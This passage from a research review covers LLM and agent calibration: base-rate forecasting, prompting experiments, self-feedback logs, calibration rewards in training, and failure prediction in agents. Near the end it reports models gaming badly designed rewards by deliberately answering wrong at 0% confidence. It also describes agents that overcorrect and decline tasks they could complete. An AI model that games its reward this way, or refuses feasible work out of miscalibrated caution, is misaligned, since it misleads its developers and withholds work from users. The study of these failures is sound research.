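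The model was trained on 7,824 questions that closed before April 2025 and tested on 1,614 that closed between August 2025 and January 2026. Its forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those from traditional corrections or from models fine-tuned for forecasting. Training on both human forecasts and outcomes improved discrimination compared with training on outcomes alone. The benefits carried over to questions from Kalshi, which were not in the training data.

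Because this model reads the question, it could in principle learn to lower forecasts of peace deals and raise forecasts of crashes. It could also pick up people's optimism from their forecasts, although the real outcomes in its training data would counteract that.

### Starting from similar cases

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. A planner chooses a set of similar finished projects, finds the distribution of their results, and estimates where the new project is likely to fall within it. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, and the consulting firm COWI developed the method for the UK Department for Transport, which published it as guidance in 2004.

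The method's first use was on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected the line to cost £320 million, including £64 million for overruns. The record of earlier projects implied an even chance of staying within £357 million and an 80% chance of staying within £400 million. The line opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £628 million in 2004 prices. The method moved the forecast in the right direction, but even the £400 million figure covered only about a quarter of the eventual overrun beyond £320 million.

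The reviewers had warned that their figures were probably too low, because the guidance assumed a project closer to construction. One project isn't enough to judge the method, since costs should exceed an 80% limit one time in five. The Netherlands, Denmark and Switzerland have since adopted versions of the method, though adoption isn't evidence that it's accurate.

A coding agent could use the same procedure with its own past tasks. Suppose it has succeeded on 35% of similar repairs, which gives odds of 35 to 65. If clear task descriptions were twice as common among its successes as among its failures, a clear description doubles the odds to 70 to 65, or a 52% chance of success. Starting from the base rate corrects the agent's average forecast, and adjusting for the description helps it distinguish likely successes from likely failures.

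The result depends on which tasks count as similar. All software repairs, repairs to the same program and repairs that touch several files may have very different success rates. A narrower group of tasks resembles the new task more closely but contains fewer cases. If four of ten tasks succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

### Asking models to take the outside view

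Telling a model to think about base rates has had small effects at best. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 forecasting questions that would be settled in December 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. It compared a plain request for a probability with 37 versions that added or changed an instruction. The table shows the average change in Brier score for six of these versions; negative numbers are improvements. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227.

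| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of how often the event happens in similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Carry out a pre-mortem | −0.008 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

A pre-mortem usually means imagining that a project has failed and explaining why. The version in one of the study's combined prompts asked the model to imagine both that the event had happened and that it hadn't, so it pushed the model less towards pessimism.

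In the main analysis, none of the improvements was statistically significant, but the harm from Bayesian reasoning was significant. A simpler analysis found a significant benefit from the first two instructions. However, it did not account for the same questions and models appearing many times in the data, so it probably overstated the certainty of the result.

The warning about overconfidence didn't make the forecasts more moderate. They were on average 13.7 points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 points for the plain request. Newer models may respond more to such warnings, since GPT-5.4 lowered its estimates when Cho and Koshiyama warned it about optimism.

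Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the more promising instructions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. A prompt that included base rates, arguments for and against, and a pre-mortem improved the score by 0.009, which could be due to chance. An earlier paper, *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), found that prompts that asked about base rates produced worse forecasts than a basic prompt.

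These experiments tested only a weak form of reference class forecasting. The models had to come up with a base rate themselves, whereas the Edinburgh reviewers worked from the records of real projects. The models date from 2024, and the questions were about world events rather than the models' own work. A better test would show an agent its success rate on similar tasks and check whether its new estimates are more accurate than using that rate every time. If they aren't, the agent has learned its average success rate but nothing about individual tasks.

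### Showing a model its own record

In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models a record of their own mistakes. Each model first played a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, stating its confidence in every answer. An answer stated at 90% confidence gained 55 points if right and lost 87 if wrong. At 99%, it gained 60 or lost 187.

The researchers then placed a log of the game, with running verdicts such as "overconfident", before each new question. These questions covered general knowledge, academic subjects and school maths. The researchers also told the model to think step by step, and tested the log and this instruction separately. The table gives averages for four models.

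| Prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 63.5% | 31.1 | 0.64 |
| Log only | 62.6% | 27.9 | 0.66 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 16.6 | 0.69 |
| Both | 77.4% | 13.0 | 0.68 |

The paper's main result is a 58% fall in calibration error, but most of this came from step-by-step reasoning, which made many more answers correct. The log reduced calibration error by only three or four points, with or without reasoning. It also didn't clearly improve discrimination, since AUROC rose slightly in one comparison and fell slightly in the other.

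A record from one kind of task may not help a model much in judging its performance on another. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B got about 12% of the school maths problems right whether or not it saw the log. Adding its accuracy to its calibration error suggests that the log lowered its average confidence from about 96% to 89%.

Fang and colleagues also tried a scoring rule in which a wrong answer lost as much as a right answer at the same confidence gained. Unlike their other rule, this one doesn't reward honest probabilities, although they say it does. A model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by claiming the highest confidence allowed. Calibration error was only about one point worse with this rule, so the models were probably reacting to the results and verdicts in the log rather than working out which probability would score best.

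Feedback can improve a model's decisions without improving its ability to tell which tasks it will succeed at. This happened for some models in the contract experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also build calibration into training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model answer questions and state the probability q that each answer was right. It earned one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q, which is the Brier score for a single answer. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

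p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

= p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest when the stated probability q equals the true probability p, because the subtracted term is zero only then. That maximum is p², so the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 35% chance of being right, stating 35% gives an average reward of 0.12, while stating 73% gives −0.02.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that required combining facts from several passages, and separately on maths. They compared it with a model trained the ordinary way, with rewards only for correct answers.

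| Training questions | Model | Calibration error, same kind of questions (points) | Calibration error, other tests (points) | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-passage | Base model | 53 | 40 | 0.54 |
| | Ordinary reward | 37 | 46 | 0.50 |
| | Calibration reward | 3 | 21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Base model | 39 | 45 | 0.53 |
| | Ordinary reward | 26 | 49 | 0.52 |
| | Calibration reward | 10 | 25 | 0.60 |

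The calibration reward barely changed accuracy on the kind of questions used in training. On other tests, it improved both calibration and discrimination, and lowering every estimate can't improve both. But calibration errors of 21 and 25 points are still large, and the other tests were all question answering, which is much closer to the training than a long programming job would be.

Changing the training reward reduced calibration error more than asking the model to reflect. On the multi-passage questions, telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a probability reduced its error only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained for calibration had an error of 9 points without this analysis.

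This kind of training doesn't always work. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a similar reward left Qwen3-14B's average confidence at 91% to 93% throughout 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers did little tuning, so a more careful attempt might have succeeded. A likely obstacle is the narrow range of starting confidence values that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes. On code, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found that even models trained for calibration mostly gave the same few confidence values to right and wrong answers.

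### Training agents to predict failure

An agent needs to predict whether a whole task will succeed, not just whether one answer is right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent stated its chance of eventual success at every step. Hathidara tried four versions of a reward that compared each estimate with how the attempt ended.

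Calibration error fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, but much of this came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Saying 5.7% every time would give a Brier score of

0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054.

The four trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so at best they did modestly better than this fixed answer.

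The agents also learned something beyond the average. Over the first three steps, their AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent that Hathidara trained only to write its confidence in the right format. They still completed about 20% of tasks.

Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement. Training had made the agent better at recognising tasks it would fail, but not which attempts were going badly. In a second environment of text adventure games, training did improve this within-task AUROC, but only in the early steps.

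Other signals can easily be mistaken for self-knowledge. In a test on recorded runs, the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments after training. In two of them, a formula using only how far the run had progressed and how much the agent had written did better.

### When the correction goes too far

An agent whose estimates are too low will decline tasks it could do. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. If it attempted 100 tasks, it would earn $20 on average. If its developers apply a correction based on an older, weaker model, and the agent then estimates a 35% chance of success on each task, it will decline all 100 and earn nothing.

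If correcting for optimism makes an agent decline tasks it could have completed, the loss is easy to miss because declined tasks produce no failures to investigate. They also produce no outcomes that could improve the correction. Having the agent attempt a random sample of the tasks it would otherwise decline would show how many it could have completed.

Subtracting the same amount from estimates won't suit every model. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its programming scores in *AgentTime*, so lowering those estimates would increase the error.

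Training can also overcorrect and make a model stop giving correct answers. If the reward consists only of the Brier term, with no point for a correct answer, a model can get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested this reward on a small Qwen model, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

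Giving a point for correct answers but doubling the Brier term causes a subtler problem. For a model that states its true chance p, the expected reward becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so giving up pays better on any question the model would probably get wrong. On one set of questions, this reward cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones, compared with rewarding correctness alone. The model had lost about half of the hard questions it could have answered. The effect varied, with accuracy hardly changing on one set of maths problems and falling to almost zero on another. The reward that Damani and colleagues used avoids this incentive, because p² is never below zero.

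Developers can make an agent more careful without lowering its estimates, by raising the probability of success it needs before it acts. If a failure would do three times as much harm as a success would do good, that threshold is 75%. If developers also subtract 12 points from an accurate estimate of 80% as a precaution, the agent will state 68% and decline a task worth attempting.
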